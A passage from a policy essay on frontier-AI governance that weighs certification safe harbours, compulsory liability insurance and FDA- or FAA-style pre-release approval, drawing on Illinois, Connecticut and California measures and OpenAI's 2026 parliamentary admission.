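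But a certificate rewards disclosure only if the certifier demands it and can tell when something is missing. Otherwise it gives the developer a defence without making it disclose more. In the earlier example, safety staff who expected 27 units of blame for a miss and 3 for a false alarm warned once the probability reached 10%. If the company's certificate cut the blame for a miss to 3 units, they would not warn until it reached 50%. The certifier's requirements would have to be good enough to make up for the lost warnings.

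Under a separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not be liable for harm such as the death or serious injury of 100 people if it had published a safety protocol, followed it, published a transparency report and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that carelessly wrote a poor protocol and then followed it could therefore escape liability.

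The bill would also waive the protocol and the report if the developer didn't reasonably foresee a material difference in risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated. This would reward developers for comparing each model only with an earlier one, which OpenAI avoided doing when it treated ChatGPT agent as High. It would also make a false alarm more burdensome than a miss, because a developer that noticed a difference would have to do and publish more.

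Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow established best practices. The safe harbors would be designed to avoid a gap in liability. A researcher who reported a flaw would have less to fear, while a developer that ignored the report would remain liable. The best-practices condition matters after the breaches of 2026, because a testing firm that mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet would probably not qualify.

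Connecticut's pilot scheme may provide some evidence on how legal protection affects disclosure. The state can approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates will help companies in court without fully shielding them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Researchers could compare how much companies disclose before and after certification. Simply comparing certified companies with those that stay out could mislead, because the companies that volunteer may be the ones with the least to hide.

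### Making insurers bear the loss

The Institute for Law & AI objects that verifiers have a financial incentive to please the developers who select and pay them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk.

Insurance could penalize errors in both directions, because an insurer that underestimates the risk will pay out more than it earns, and one that overestimates it will lose customers to a cheaper rival. After a disaster, the public blames only those who underestimated the risk. An insurer also has to express its judgment as a price, so it can't protect itself with a phrase like "cannot rule out". If it charges $15 million a year for $1 billion of cover, it presumably puts the chance of paying out in full that year below 1.5%.

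An insurer's loss stops at the limit of the policy. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, and the policy covers $1 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $10 million. A safeguard that halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $250 million a year and the insurer's expected payment by $5 million. If the safeguard cost $20 million, the insurer would have little reason to insist on it. Legislators could require more cover, but few insurers could survive a claim of $50 billion.

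Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are almost none for catastrophes caused by AI. If many companies used the same flawed model, their claims could all arrive at once. Some insurers would prefer not to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide "one way or the other" on insurers' requests to exclude these risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to the government to carry insurance that explicitly covers them.

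A liability insurer pays only when its customer is liable. If a certificate or a published protocol protects the developer from lawsuits, the insurer has less to lose from a disaster and less reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. Compulsory insurance would therefore work poorly alongside a broad legal shield, even though both appeal to people who distrust government regulators.

### A regulator that approves models

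Some early proposals for regulating frontier AI were based on how the FDA approves drugs. A developer would have to run experiments that met a minimum standard, and could release a model only if the government approved the results. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, whose reputation theory explains some of the FDA's behaviour, and Carson Ezell concluded that a simple copy of drug approval would be a poor fit for frontier AI.

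Carpenter and Ezell saw several problems with approving AI the way drugs are approved. A drug is a fixed substance, whereas the AI product a regulator would approve is hard to define. Harms from AI may also be so uncertain that nobody can attach probabilities to them, the risks may spread from one place to another, and many companies may be involved in a model between its training and its use. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval permanently, and thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could overcome some of the problems.

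Tests have since improved, as AISI's simulated networks show, but the product is still hard to define. Ball observed in 2025 that developers were already updating their models almost weekly, and argued that the law should regulate the company instead of the model. Illinois regulates both, asking for a company-wide safety framework and a report on each new or substantially modified model.

Support for approval has come even from an AI developer, Anthropic. In 2024 the company wanted third-party testing to evolve gradually, according to an analysis of SB 813 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees American aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological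 weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the regulator could block or reverse a release.

A company that fears blame might want such a regulator, because after a disaster it could point to the regulator's approval. But Amodei was also offering to give up control over his own company's launches, which is a lot to give up for protection from blame. Strict rules might also burden Anthropic's smaller rivals more than Anthropic, or he may have thought the danger had grown.

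None of the American measures described here lets an official refuse a release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary review of new models, according to Latham & Watkins, and the September accord was also voluntary. Newsom asked experts to advise by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures for California, including a government-verified "kill switch". The European Commission comes closest to having the power to refuse a release, but developers don't need its approval before a launch.

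A regulator that had to approve AI models before release might also fear different errors than the FDA does. The FDA's wrong refusals usually stay hidden. But if an AI regulator refused a model, a company in another country might release a similar one within months, and everyone could see whether it did harm. If it didn't, the refused developer could point to the rival model and to its own lost revenue. Wrong refusals would then be more embarrassing than they are for the FDA, and that might push the AI regulator to approve models too readily.

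### Accepting blame

OpenAI accepted some blame in October 2026, when it admitted at an Australian parliamentary hearing that its response had been "not good enough". Miller and Reeves found that elected executives keep more support by accepting responsibility, which gives some reason to expect the admission to help OpenAI. Although the company doesn't need votes, it needs the trust of its customers and of the legislators who may regulate it.

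The admission was also limited, because a company that criticises its own response concedes that it behaved badly after something went wrong, but not that it caused the problem. It may also have carried little legal risk, because parliamentary privilege generally prevents lawyers from using such evidence against a witness in an Australian court. In the United States, lawyers can usually quote a company's own statements against it, so admitting fault for the Hugging Face breach would have been much riskier once California had sued. If OpenAI admits fault in that case before a court or its own records force it to, that will be better evidence that it is willing to accept blame.
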